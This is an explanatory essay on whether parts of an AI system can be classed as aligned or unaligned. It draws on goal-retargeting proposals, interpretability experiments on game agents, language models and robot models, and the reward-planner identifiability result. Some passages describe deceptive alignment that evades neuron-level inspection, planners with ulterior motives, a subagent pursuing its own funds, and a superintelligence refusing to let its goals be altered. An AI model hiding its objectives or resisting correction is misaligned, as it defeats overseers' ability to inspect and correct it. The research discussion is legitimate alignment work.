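# Whether Components of an AI System Can Be Classed as Aligned or Unaligned

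## What does it mean to call part of an AI system aligned?

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to pursue what people want. "Aligned" most naturally describes a whole system, such as a chatbot or a robot, but researchers also apply it to components, which are parts that someone can pick out and, at least in principle, replace. They speak of an aligned reward model, a misaligned subagent, a safety direction in a network's weights, or the one bad model in an otherwise good team. What "aligned" could mean for a component depends on what it means for the whole system, and people already disagree about that.

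### Alignment of a whole system

Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, defines an AI as aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. Under this well-known, narrow definition, only motive matters, so an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its owner prefers them to oranges is still aligned. Better information would improve the assistant without making it more aligned. Christiano adds that asking whether a system is aligned may not make sense if the system is very weak, such as one that cannot recognise or communicate with its operator. This caveat is relevant to components because most are far simpler than the systems that contain them.

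Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, defines a system as aligned if it pursues some combination of different humans' values and does not significantly pursue other values that could affect humanity's long-term future. The second condition rules out an assistant that shops faithfully for its owner while quietly building up funds for a project of its own. For everyday cases, the two definitions can be simplified to say that an aligned system pursues what the relevant people want and does not significantly pursue anything that conflicts with it.

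Both definitions mention two parties, the system and the people. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) state in *The self-unalignment problem* that alignment is a relation between a system A and a system H, so the nature of H affects what alignment means in practice. For example, if an assistant with a fixed habit of keeping the house cool moves from a family that likes the cold to one that hates it, it may stop being aligned although nothing inside it has changed.

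H's goals are also seldom consistent. Kulveit and Hadshar model H as a set of parts with different goals, a shared world model, and a mechanism that turns those goals into action. "What H wants" can then mean the output of that mechanism, the goals of the individual parts, or the output of some better mechanism. In one of their examples, a person asks an AI assistant for help with being more productive at work. An assistant that treats this request as final may try to weaken the person's interest in friends, family and sport.

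Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, also call alignment a binary relation, and they find that researchers disagree about both what should be aligned and what it should be aligned with. People who want reliable task performance focus on aligning the AI's locally measurable behaviour, while those who worry about social harm focus on the AI as deployed in a realistic setting. Those who fear a takeover by very capable AI focus on the system's optimization target, the state of affairs toward which it steers. An optimization target is arguably less than the whole system, so this last definition already involves some talk of aligned parts.

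Alignment can also be a matter of degree. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) treats it as the amount of overlap between the ways two agents rank outcomes. LaCroix (2026) would ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up for it. Anyone who wants to class components as aligned or unaligned therefore has to specify the people and set a threshold first. Both steps may be feasible, and after them one can consider the components themselves.

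### The kinds of part people have in mind

Designed modules are the easiest components to identify. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) describes the computer scientist Yann LeCun's proposed architecture for autonomous AI, which includes a perception module that estimates the current state of the world, an actor that proposes sequences of actions, a world model that predicts where those actions would lead, and a cost module. The cost module has a hard-wired part for basic needs such as pain and hunger, and a trainable critic that predicts the hard-wired part's future output.

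For a simpler example, suppose a household robot has a world model, which predicts the results of each action; a planner, which searches for a good sequence of actions; and a value model, which scores the predicted results by how well they suit the family. Someone tells the robot to put a cup away in a closed cabinet. The planner first tests a plan that starts with grasping the cup. The world model predicts that the robot would then face a closed door with its hand full, and the value model gives that result a low score. The planner then tests a plan that starts with opening the door.

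The example of the cup and the cabinet comes from *Agentic Robotics* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of current robot systems. *Agentic Robotics* also warns anyone drawing such diagrams that predicting, planning and judging success are functions, which may share a component or be spread across several. The robot model DreamZero, for instance, models future video and actions jointly, so there is no obvious boundary between a world model and a planner.

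The parts of a trained network that might be called aligned or unaligned are weights, neurons and directions. An edge detector, a neuron that responds to the boundary between light and dark in a picture, is one of the simplest parts. A direction is a vector in the network's activations or weights along which some trait of its behaviour varies. For example, shifting a chatbot's activations one way along a direction might make its replies more flattering.

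A subagent is a part that people can usefully describe as having goals of its own, such as a purchasing routine inside the household assistant that keeps finding ways to get bigger orders approved. A whole model can also be part of a larger system. Hu and colleagues report an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generated target positions for a robot's hand, and a separate motion layer that involved no learning moved the hand. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) goes one level higher and treats entire AI systems as members of a mixed society of humans and machines.

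### What the label can claim

Someone who calls the assistant's value model "aligned" might be making any of these claims:

- The value model has goals of its own, and they are good ones.
- It contributes to good behaviour in this assistant.
- It would contribute to good behaviour in any system that contained it.

The claim about goals assumes that the part has goals. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test for this by defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A mouse that runs right because the cheese is usually on the right will learn to run left if the cheese moves. A rock that happens to block a pipe would do nothing different if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent, even if the blockage is useful.

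A transistor lets current through when the voltage at its gate is high. If someone rewires the circuit so that the current sounds an alarm instead of opening a door, the transistor still works the same way. Similarly, the edge detector responds to the same edges whatever the rest of the network does with its output. Neither has goals, so calling either one aligned or unaligned is a category mistake if the claim is about its goals.

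The test is strict. A thermostat fails it because an existing thermostat would not adjust if somebody turned the heater into a cooler. The thermostat and its designers together pass, since designers who knew about the change would probably have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, the training process counts as an agent but the frozen policy it produces generally does not. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a looser standard, which requires only that one can usefully understand a thing's behaviour as an attempt to optimise some objective. A thermostat might meet this standard, but a transistor hardly would, because engineers can describe its behaviour completely without mentioning aims.

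Checking a network piece by piece can miss deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real objective until it can safely pursue it. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes one such method, examining a model one neuron at a time, and rejects it as extremely bad. No single neuron can be deceptively aligned, so every neuron passes. The network may still be deceptive, because deception lies in how the components interact.

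None of the household assistant's modules clearly passes the test either. The world model predicts that the milk will boil over whether or not anything acts on the prediction. The value model gives a clean kitchen the same high score however the score is used. The planner comes closest, since it would choose differently if its actions had different predicted effects. But it gets those predictions from the world model and its scores from the value model, and with another family's value model attached, it would search just as hard for plans that suit that family. Only the assembled robot has anything much like goals of its own. Kenton and colleagues explicitly allow that goal-directed behaviour can emerge from components that are not agents.

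One could still call the value model aligned by itself, because its ranking of outcomes overlaps with the family's. This uses the overlap definition from *A General Language Assistant* without its requirement of two agents. That is reasonable, and like calling a map accurate, it describes what the value model represents and leaves open how anyone uses it.

The claim about a part's contribution to this assistant doesn't require the part to have goals, but it does require a standard of good behaviour, a range of situations and something to compare with. The usual comparison is to replace the part, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the robot behaves better or worse. Engineers already work this way for other reasons. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls the world model descriptive and the planner normative, and warns that conflating them hides whether a failure came from wrong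 predictions or from a wrong objective or search. Keeping the roles separate lets engineers use different planners with one world model, or different world models with one planner.

With an accurate world model, the robot assistant never mixes bleach with ammonia, because it predicts toxic gas and the value model scores that prediction very low. With a world model that lacks this piece of chemistry, the robot may mix them on cleaning day, even if its planner and value model are the same. The accurate world model therefore contributes to good behaviour, but that is a weak reason to call it "aligned". The robot with the less accurate model is still trying to serve the family, so on Christiano's definition it is an aligned robot making a terrible mistake. Swapping in a value model that ignored the family's health could produce the same fumes, but it would also change what the robot pursues.

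Großmann similarly argues that, for whole systems, an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may do none, so people have to specify the target before they see the outcomes. Credit for good behaviour is also hard to divide among components. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems that act, does not locate alignment in any single component. In this framework, models generate proposals, policies select actions, constraints define which actions are admissible, and governance adjusts the thresholds. Alignment emerges from the interaction. Someone who accepts that picture can still report what difference swapping a component makes, but the finding is about that component in combination with the rest of the system.

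A component that contributes to good behaviour in one system may not do so in another. If a burglar connected the accurate world model to a value model that rewards stealing jewellery, it would still predict correctly when a family leaves the house and which window latch will give, but those predictions would now help with a burglary. The planner would help too, since it looks for high-scoring plans whatever the scores reward. The original value model seems most likely to still count as aligned outside its own system, because it contains the family's preferences.

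Even there, *ALBA*, a critique of one of Christiano's proposals, gives some reason for doubt. It describes a reward function that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances, and denies that "aligned" makes sense independently of an agent's capacity. The assistant's value model might, for example, score the playroom as tidy whenever the cameras show no toys on the floor. A weak planner earns the score by putting the toys in a box. A much stronger one might find that locking the children out permanently earns it more reliably. Both robots have the same value model, but the stronger planner reaches outcomes that the model had always scored wrongly.

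These cases call for two sorts of label. A context-free label applies to a part in any system that contains it. A contextual label describes what the part contributes to one particular system in one range of situations. That range can be wide. For example, "safe in this robot, in any ordinary kitchen" is still a contextual label. A well-meaning subagent moved to a new system can do a lot of damage there if it has false beliefs about its surroundings. Even so, people probably use context-free labels most readily when they picture a part as a small agent, because an agent seems to keep its goals wherever it goes.

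### What a clean classification would require

Components can be sorted cleanly into aligned and unaligned only if three conditions hold. First, every component has one of the two labels. Second, a component keeps its label when it is moved to another system, as long as the people whose wishes count stay the same. Third, the labels together determine whether the whole system is aligned, so two assistants with the same labels on corresponding components must be either both aligned or both unaligned.

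Mass meets all of these conditions. Every part of a robot has a mass and keeps that mass when moved to a different robot, and the masses of the parts add up to the mass of the whole robot. A part also keeps its colour when moved, but the colours of all the parts do not determine whether the robot can climb stairs.

Labelling every part of a system as aligned or unaligned is already difficult for the edge detector, unless "aligned" means something other than having good goals. It is also difficult for a network like DreamZero, where it is unclear what the parts are. The world model example showed the difficulty of keeping a part's label the same when the part is moved. Yudkowsky (2018) argues in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole without some further assumption. Christiano replies that he is not arguing that "a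 system made of aligned neurons is aligned".

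## Can an AI's goals be separated from its knowledge and planning?

Components would be easiest to classify in a system that keeps its goals in one part and its knowledge and planning in others. Only the part holding the goals would be classed as aligned or unaligned. The other parts would need no label because they would serve any goals, just as a car goes wherever its driver steers it. An engineer could then align an unaligned system by changing only its goals.

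### Four ingredients of an agent

Someone making a cup of tea needs a goal (the tea), implementation capacity (hands and legs), situational awareness (knowing where the kettle is) and planning capacity (working out that going downstairs and switching the kettle on will lead to tea). An agent missing any of these wouldn't get much done, but they can come from different sources.

A person who consults a career coach sets the goals, describes their situation and carries out the plan, so the coach only does the planning. A doctor who runs tests and prescribes a treatment for the patient to follow at home supplies both knowledge of the situation and a plan. The party that receives the plan may not be a full agent. A publicly traded company has the goal of maximising shareholder value, but its board does the thinking. When a patient is in a coma, the doctor supplies everything except the goal,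 which comes from the patient's wishes.

Software makes finer divisions possible. A programmer could write the goal in a text file, use one model to describe the situation and another to propose plans, and have ordinary code carry out the actions. Other code, called scaffolding, would pass information between the parts. Many language-model agents already work partly like this, since their scaffolding sends a written goal with each call to the model.

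These cases show that goals can be separate from the rest of an agent in some possible agents, but not that they are separate in every agent. In a human brain or a single trained network, all four ingredients may be present but intertwined.

Even a separate planner might not be neutral. It could have ulterior motives, like a financial adviser who earns commission on certain funds. Planning without ulterior motives seems possible, since a homeowner can work out how to break into their own house without wanting to burgle anyone. But developers may find it hard to train a strong general-purpose planner that doesn't pick up goals of its own, and users may fear that the developers added some deliberately. The owner of such a system could write excellent goals in the text file and still get plans that serve other goals.

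Milder biases are less worrying. A friend who would never suggest breaking the law gives biased advice, but a habit of leaving out certain plans is unlikely to turn into a pursuit of power.

### Retargeting the search

People assembled the agents above from parts they already understood. Training produces a network with no labels on it, so anyone who wants to change its goals must first find them. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has a plan for this. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, starts from the idea of excellent interpretability tools, which would let researchers work out what the computations inside a network do. He then makes two assumptions:

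- The AI forms an internal concept of something that people would want it to aim at, such as human values or the user's intentions. This relies on some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which says roughly that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts when they study the same world.
- Training gives the AI a general-purpose search process. This would make it a mesa-optimizer, a product of training that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the training objective.

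A search process is general-purpose if it accepts any goal. For example, a route finder that can plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle can also plan one from Los Angeles to Sacramento. It can solve the second problem as a step towards the first. A search that accepts any goal can call itself on each subproblem, which is one reason to expect training to produce such a search.

Suppose a single trained network controls a household robot, and its search process looks for plans that make the family smile at the camera. Under Wentworth's plan, a researcher would find this search process and the network's concept of what the family intends, then rewire the search or set its input so that it aims at that concept. The network's knowledge of kitchens and its skill at planning would stay the same.

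If this worked, it would eliminate the problem of making a trained system pursue the objective its designers chose (inner alignment), but not the problem of choosing a good objective (outer alignment). Wentworth thinks researchers would probably have to compose the target in the AI's internal language instead of picking out a ready-made concept, and he guesses that the user's intentions would be easier to express than human values. Researchers would probably also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, to prevent a misaligned AI from emerging in the meantime. He does not think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. But *The Plan* (2025), his research update from the end of that year, still ends with the goal of finding a good target among the AI's concepts and retargeting the search.

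### Heuristics tuned to the old goal

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, called the proposal an interesting baseline but doubted that the systems people care about will contain a search of this kind. Search takes a lot of computation. A system that can perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans and choose the best. It might compare ten plans, or a million, and then most of the work of finding a good plan is in generating those few candidates. Retargeting the search may not change how the system generates them.

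Suppose the household robot has spent years with a family that has no garden, and has learned never to propose plans that involve going outside. It then moves to a family that wants its tomatoes watered. An engineer installs a value model that scores healthy tomatoes very highly, but the robot still compares only indoor plans, so it never waters the tomatoes and they die.

Wentworth objected that search doesn't have to mean trying everything. A*, a standard algorithm for finding routes, decides where to look next by using a heuristic, which estimates how far each place is from the goal. Shah replied that A* has the same problem, because changing the goal requires changing the heuristic, and good heuristics are very specific to the setting and the goal.

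A small example shows what can go wrong. Imagine a line of positions numbered from −10 to 10, on which A* starts at 0 and moves one position at a time. It gives each position *n* a score:

score(*n*) = steps taken from 0 to *n* + estimated steps from *n* to the goal

A* always expands the position with the lowest score. Expanding a position means checking whether it is the goal and, if it isn't, adding its neighbours to the list of candidates. Suppose the goal is +10 and the heuristic is the distance to +10, which is 10 − *n*. Position 3 scores 3 + 7 = 10, and every other position from 0 to 10 also scores 10. Position −1 scores 1 + 11 = 12. A* therefore goes straight to the right and expands 11 positions, including the start and the goal.

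Now suppose someone changes the goal to −10 but keeps the old heuristic. The scores stay the same, so A* expands the 11 positions from 0 to 10 before it expands −1. It then expands the ten positions on the left, whose scores rise from 12 to 30. In total, it expands all 21 positions on the line to reach the goal.

The result is worse if the programmer has saved memory by making A* discard every position that scores above 10. This rule did no harm when the goal was +10, because every position on the route scored exactly 10. With the goal at −10, A* discards position −1 at once and never reaches the goal.

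A heuristic that takes the goal's position *g* as an input solves both problems. The heuristic becomes |*n* − *g*|, the distance from *n* to the current goal. When *g* is −10, every position from 0 to −10 scores 10 and position +1 scores 12, so A* goes straight left.

| Goal | Heuristic | Positions expanded | If A* discards scores above 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +10 | distance to +10 | 11 | arrives |
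| −10 | distance to +10 | 21 | never arrives |
| −10 | distance to *g* | 11 | arrives |

In the version that failed, the goal was in effect stored in both the arrival test and the heuristic, and someone changed only the test. A goal can be separated from the rest of a system only if every part that depends on the goal receives it as an input. The gardenless robot also fails this condition, because its habit of staying indoors depends on what the old family wanted but takes no input from the value model.

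Wentworth thinks a trained system could meet the condition, because a search process can derive heuristics from the environment. One method is relaxation, which drops some of a problem's constraints and uses the solution to the easier problem as an estimate. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, a useful heuristic for travel between any two points. The heuristic |*n* − *g*| is of the same type. Wentworth expects trained systems to contain general methods for generating heuristics, along with some stored heuristics that are specific to an environment but not to a goal.

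Shah then described two systems that Wentworth might have in mind. In the first, the whole AI is a single search with a single goal. Training would then favor shortcuts that work only for that goal, just as a programmer who knew the goal would always be +10 might write 10 − *n*. In the second, the search is a subroutine that the rest of the AI calls with many different subgoals. This search would have to take goals as inputs, but most of the work of alignment would be in the part that chooses the subgoals, and Shah wasn't sure how retargeting the search would help with that.

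Wentworth said that he was imagining something like the subroutine, except that the search would choose many of the subgoals as it called itself. Shah asked whether the plan was to replace whatever part sets the search's targets with a fixed concept such as "human values". If that wouldn't cripple the AI, he asked, why wouldn't training have already put in a fixed concept of reward? Wentworth answered that only the outermost call needs a new target. When a robot searches for a way to make dinner, it may call the search again to find a pan, and again to open the cupboard. Those inner calls should keep their original targets.

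Shah also doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human, even with perfect tools for reading and editing the brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, citing a colleague whose tasks had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. But he said that most people seldom use their ability to take on such varied tasks and act mainly on stored habits, so a person with a fixed target would be single-minded in a way that normal humans are not.

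By the end, Shah agreed that a trained program could plausibly have the structure Wentworth described. He saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on such a program, though he expected more problems to appear once someone worked out the details. He still thought that real systems would be more closely tuned to the domains they trained on, with search playing a smaller role. The remaining disagreement was therefore mostly about what training produces.

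Another commenter illustrated the efficiency problem with the chess program Stockfish, which combines search with heuristics useful only for winning and a table of solved endgames. If someone gave it a new goal involving its number of pawns, the search would still run, but the heuristics would no longer help and the table would need recomputing. The commenter expected retargeted AIs to lose to AIs with heuristics for their own goals. Others replied that such specialised systems wouldn't be the general AIs that pose most of the risk, and that inefficiency might not matter if people retargeted all the powerful AIs. Retargeting may therefore still work as a safety measure, but a system that pursues a new goal much less well than its old one still has some of the old goal built into its other parts.

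Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that the first powerful minds will have a clearly defined place where a goal is stored. He expects them to resemble spaghetti code, with messily connected kludges and eventual behaviour that depends on how the mind resolves its internal tensions. He thinks that making an AI with anything like a stable "goal slot" would take a mastery of cognition that people are very unlikely to gain by simply trying to build a mind that works. He does expect a full superintelligence to have resolved its tensions and to act as if it had a particular goal, and he guesses that its architecture would be cleanly organised too, but by then it wouldn't let anyone alter the slot.

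### Planning inside game-playing agents

Behaviour alone can't settle the dispute between Wentworth and his critics, because different pairings of a goal with a planner can produce the same behaviour. Researchers have therefore looked inside trained agents. Some of the most detailed work is on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push may make a level unsolvable.

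Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a Sokoban agent that had learned by trial and reward, with no built-in world model or search. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the agent's activations what would happen at each square. One set predicted whether, and from which direction, the agent would step onto the square, and another predicted whether, and in which direction, a box would leave it. These probes performed far better than similar probes given only the board. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the agent had extra time before its first move.

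Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added the probes' vectors to the agent's activations to suppress the short route and encourage the long one. The agent solved 90% to 99% of the walking levels by the long way, depending on the layer they edited, compared with 28% to 34% when the vectors came from random probes. For the pushing levels, the range was 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random probes. The agent therefore had a plan that researchers could read, change and trace through to its actions.

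In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined another network of the same design and sorted its 96 channels, each of which is a map of the board. They found that 59 channels carried the plan; one might be highly active at squares from which a box will move right, for example. Another eight mainly marked the locations of targets, with some marking boxes or the agent. Erasing what the plan channels had stored from earlier steps cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Doing it to a random 37 of the plan channels still cut the rate by 41.3%, so the larger number of plan channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

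The network builds its plan by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. When a path meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and removes its last few steps, which lets an alternative form. The same weights extend paths everywhere on the board. When Taufeeque and colleagues made those weights 1.4 times as strong, an agent that had trained only on 10×10 boards solved a 40×40 level.

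This is much like the heuristic |*n* − *g*|. The positions of the targets enter the network as inputs, and the same machinery plans towards them wherever they are. But the positions are only part of the goal. The idea that boxes belong on targets is built into the weights that start the paths, so changing an input couldn't make the agent line the boxes up along a wall instead. Soares's critics can point to a recognisable planner that training produced by itself, but not to a general-purpose one.

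*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) tested Wentworth's idea more directly in Craftax, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft that rewards players for many achievements. The agent was a network of about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps. Linear probes on its activations predicted its next achievement, and the next item it would gather or craft, with high accuracy. Probes given only the game's display of the world did equally well, so the results gave no evidence that the agent stored a current goal. Adding the probes' vectors to the agent's activations didn't make it pursue anything else.

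Changing the weights worked better. The experimenter trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each on a single reward, such as killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water, with a heavy penalty for large weight changes. The experimenter then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to make the original as good at the new task as the retrained copy. When the experimenter transplanted the weights for two tasks at once, the agent usually pursued both.

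The experimenter interprets the transplanted weights as reflexes that respond to immediate conditions, without long-term planning. The weights for hunting zombies also overlapped a lot with those for hunting skeletons, which requires similar skills. The agent's goals could be separated from one another to some extent, but each came with its own skills, and there was no common planner that an engineer could give an arbitrary new goal.

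### Goals in language models and robots

Language models seem more promising for retargeting, since they can be given goals in words and have learned about almost everything people might ask for. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to navigate to a goal square on a text grid. Using probes, they reconstructed a rough map of the grid from the model's activations. Even on the largest grids (15×15), the map placed the agent and the goal, on average, less than two squares from their true positions.

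Maps decoded from the model's activations help to separate mistakes of knowledge from differences in goals. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. These moves may still have been aimed at the goal square, but based on slightly inaccurate information about where things were.

Other moves are harder to explain this way. When Arghal and colleagues added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the model's non-optimal moves went towards the key. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a piece of general knowledge was acting as a small goal that was not in the prompt.

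Changing the goal by editing the model's activations was also difficult. Arghal and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces some of a network's activations with those from another run, to move either the agent or the goal square in the model's representation of the grid. In these preliminary tests, the model's choice of actions changed only when they patched every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. The information that guides behaviour may therefore be spread across many places in the network, even if a probe can read it in one.

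A model's actions can also conflict with its evaluation of its options. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B and two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on another grid and in a simulated online shop. Linear probes on a model's activations could often identify which of the available actions was better. On the grid, the probe identified the best action but the model chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of situations. In less than 2%, the model made a good choice but the probe was wrong.

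Luo and colleagues found that pushing the activations along the probe's own direction had limited and inconsistent effects. They had more success with a direction based on how activations naturally change when one option becomes better than another. A controller that combined this direction with the probe raised the larger Qwen model's average score in the shop from 0.358 to 0.452, out of a maximum of 1. These models, then, contain something like a value model, but it is only loosely connected to their actions. An engineer who found and corrected it might see little change in behaviour.

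Other attempts to steer agents by editing their internal states have had even less effect. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), steering a model towards a chosen action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering it in a random direction. The experiment tested only certain layers and directions, so a better edit might have worked. *STAGE* (2026) reports a similar preliminary test on the robot model OpenVLA. A probe could read the target object from the model's hidden states, but replacing the states at one layer with those for a different target had little effect on the robot's actions.

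The clearest success so far is also in a robot model. In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) studied π0.5, which controls a simulated robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. In one scene, the instruction was to pick up the bowl on the stove and put it on a plate, while another bowl stood on a wooden cabinet. Perales Valdes and Garg left the instruction alone and changed only the network's internal representation of the word "stove". Using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many simpler features, they replaced the features for "stove" with those for "wooden cabinet". After the best edit, at the first layer they tested, the robot moved the bowl from the cabinet in all 20 runs. Random replacements never had this effect in that scene.

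No single feature seemed to hold the goal. When Perales Valdes and Garg removed features one at a time, the robot still completed its original task at least 80% of the time in 39 of 40 tests. Redirecting the robot didn't require the autoencoder. Adding one fixed vector to the representation of the goal word worked in 8 to 10 out of 10 runs when the vector was twice its natural size.

Whether the edits worked depended heavily on depth. The part of π0.5 that reads the instruction and the images has 18 layers (0 to 17). Replacing the representation of the goal word worked up to layer 6 when the goal was a location, but only up to layer 2 when it was a type of object. When Perales Valdes and Garg also replaced the representations of the rest of the instruction and the camera images, they could redirect the robot up to layer 13. An edit at layer 0 is almost the same as changing the word in the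 instruction, so its success confirms that the robot receives its goal as an input. Deeper in the network, the goal apparently spreads from that word into the representation of the scene and is no longer stored separately.

Perales Valdes and Garg also had to choose their scenes carefully, because instructions often have no effect on what robot models do in these tests. In one set of ten tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts with no instruction. It had presumably learned what to do from the look of the scene, much as the old A* heuristic always led towards +10. Someone who checked the instruction in such a scene and called it aligned would have checked very little of what determines the robot's behaviour.

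## Does the label of one part depend on the others?

According to the mutual dependence objection, nobody can say what one part of a system does, or what it means, without knowing the other parts. An engineer who finds the part that holds the system's goal may therefore still be unable to say whether that part is aligned. The same value model could lead to opposite behaviour with a different planner, or refer to something else after a change in the world model.

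The objection combines three arguments that don't all prove the same thing. Different pairs of parts can produce identical behaviour, so we can't tell from behaviour which part is the good one. A system's goals refer to the world through its concepts, so new concepts can change a goal. And ways of thinking that are harmless separately can be harmful together.

### One behaviour, many pairs of parts

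Suppose the household robot must either tidy the playroom or wreck it. A value model called R gives tidying a score of +1 and wrecking −1. The opposite value model, −R, gives tidying −1 and wrecking +1. The robot's planner is either a maximiser, which picks the action with the highest score, or a minimiser, which picks the one with the lowest. If a tidy room counts as +1 for the family and a wrecked one as −1, the four possible robots have these results:

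| | Value model R | Value model −R | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximiser | tidies: +1 | wrecks: −1 | 0 |
| Minimiser | wrecks: −1 | tidies: +1 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | |

Only the combination of a reward function and a planner can be good or bad. A planner that maximises the reward R and one that minimises −R both tidy the room, and a family that only watches can't tell them apart. Nor can the family credit the tidy room to the reward or the planner alone. R leads to a tidy room with the maximiser and a wrecked room with the minimiser, so its average effect over the two planners is zero. The same is true of −R, and of each planner averaged over the two rewards.

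R doesn't represent the family's wishes on its own, because −R contains the same information with the order reversed, and the planner determines which end of the scale counts as good. Engineers often write objectives as costs to be minimised, and LeCun's architecture has a cost module whose output the rest of the system is designed to keep low. If someone moved a working cost module into a robot whose planner treated high scores as good, the robot would wreck rooms even though neither part was broken.

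Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They wanted to know whether a machine could work out what people want by watching them. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives the value of each action in each situation, and the planner p turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes, so it needn't be a maximiser. Every planner p has an opposite, −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with the reversed one. In symbols, −p(R) = p(−R), and therefore:

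−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

So (p, R) and (−p, −R) always behave identically. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always some planner that ignores its reward function and produces that behaviour. Watching for longer doesn't help, since the result holds even for an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation. A helper that doesn't know the reward function also risks a large loss, because whatever it does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

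### Why simplicity is not enough

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably favour "maximiser of R" over "minimiser of −R", even though the second looks like a roundabout way of saying the first. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Two minus signs add very little to a program, so the two descriptions are about equally simple, and the choice of programming language could decide which is shorter.

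They also describe three absurd pairs that fit any policy:

- A planner that follows the policy regardless, with a reward of zero for everything.
- A planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.
- The previous pair with both signs reversed.

The three absurd pairs describe someone who wants nothing, someone who wants exactly what they do and never makes a mistake, and someone whose every action is the worst available by their own standards. All three are about as simple as an explanation can be. Running any pair that fits the policy generates the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy, and each absurd pair needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code.

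A sensible account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account would treat this as a bias, but would also have to specify how strong it is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider penalising slow programs, but this doesn't help, because the planner that just follows the policy runs about as fast as the policy does. Requiring a simple goal or a simple planner doesn't help either, since each absurd pair already has a trivial goal or a trivial planner.

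One critic replied that the same argument would imply that simplicity is useless in physics. A physicist could explain the whole history of the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that happens next, but physicists still find simplicity useful. The critic added that a sensible account of a person could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate that person's behaviour. Armstrong answered that simplicity would still fail to distinguish a pair from its double negative. The critic seems right that the conjecture needs more support, but the objection doesn't solve the double-negative problem.

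The ambiguity is harmless if we only want to predict what the robot will do. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that people can use either of two physical theories that always make the same predictions. The ambiguity matters when someone changes a part. Suppose an engineer assumes that the tidy robot is a maximiser of R and replaces its planner with a faster maximiser. If the robot was really a minimiser of −R, it will now maximise −R and wreck the playroom. The two descriptions agree only while the original planner and reward stay together, but a context-free label is supposed to hold even when they are separated.

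### Evidence from outside and inside

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what an agent wants or how well it plans, which don't come from the agent's behaviour. For example, the assumption that people mostly try to get what they want would rule out the minimiser. Armstrong later suggests others, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs and that a red face and shouting are signs of anger. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must share many assumptions like these.

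For a designed robot, the documentation could state in one line the assumption that higher scores are better. R is then the good value model in every robot that follows this convention. The averages of zero in the table also depend on the two planners being equally common. If 95% of robots contain maximisers, installing R in a randomly chosen robot has an average effect of 0.95 − 0.05 = +0.9. R's label is still contextual, but it applies to many robots.

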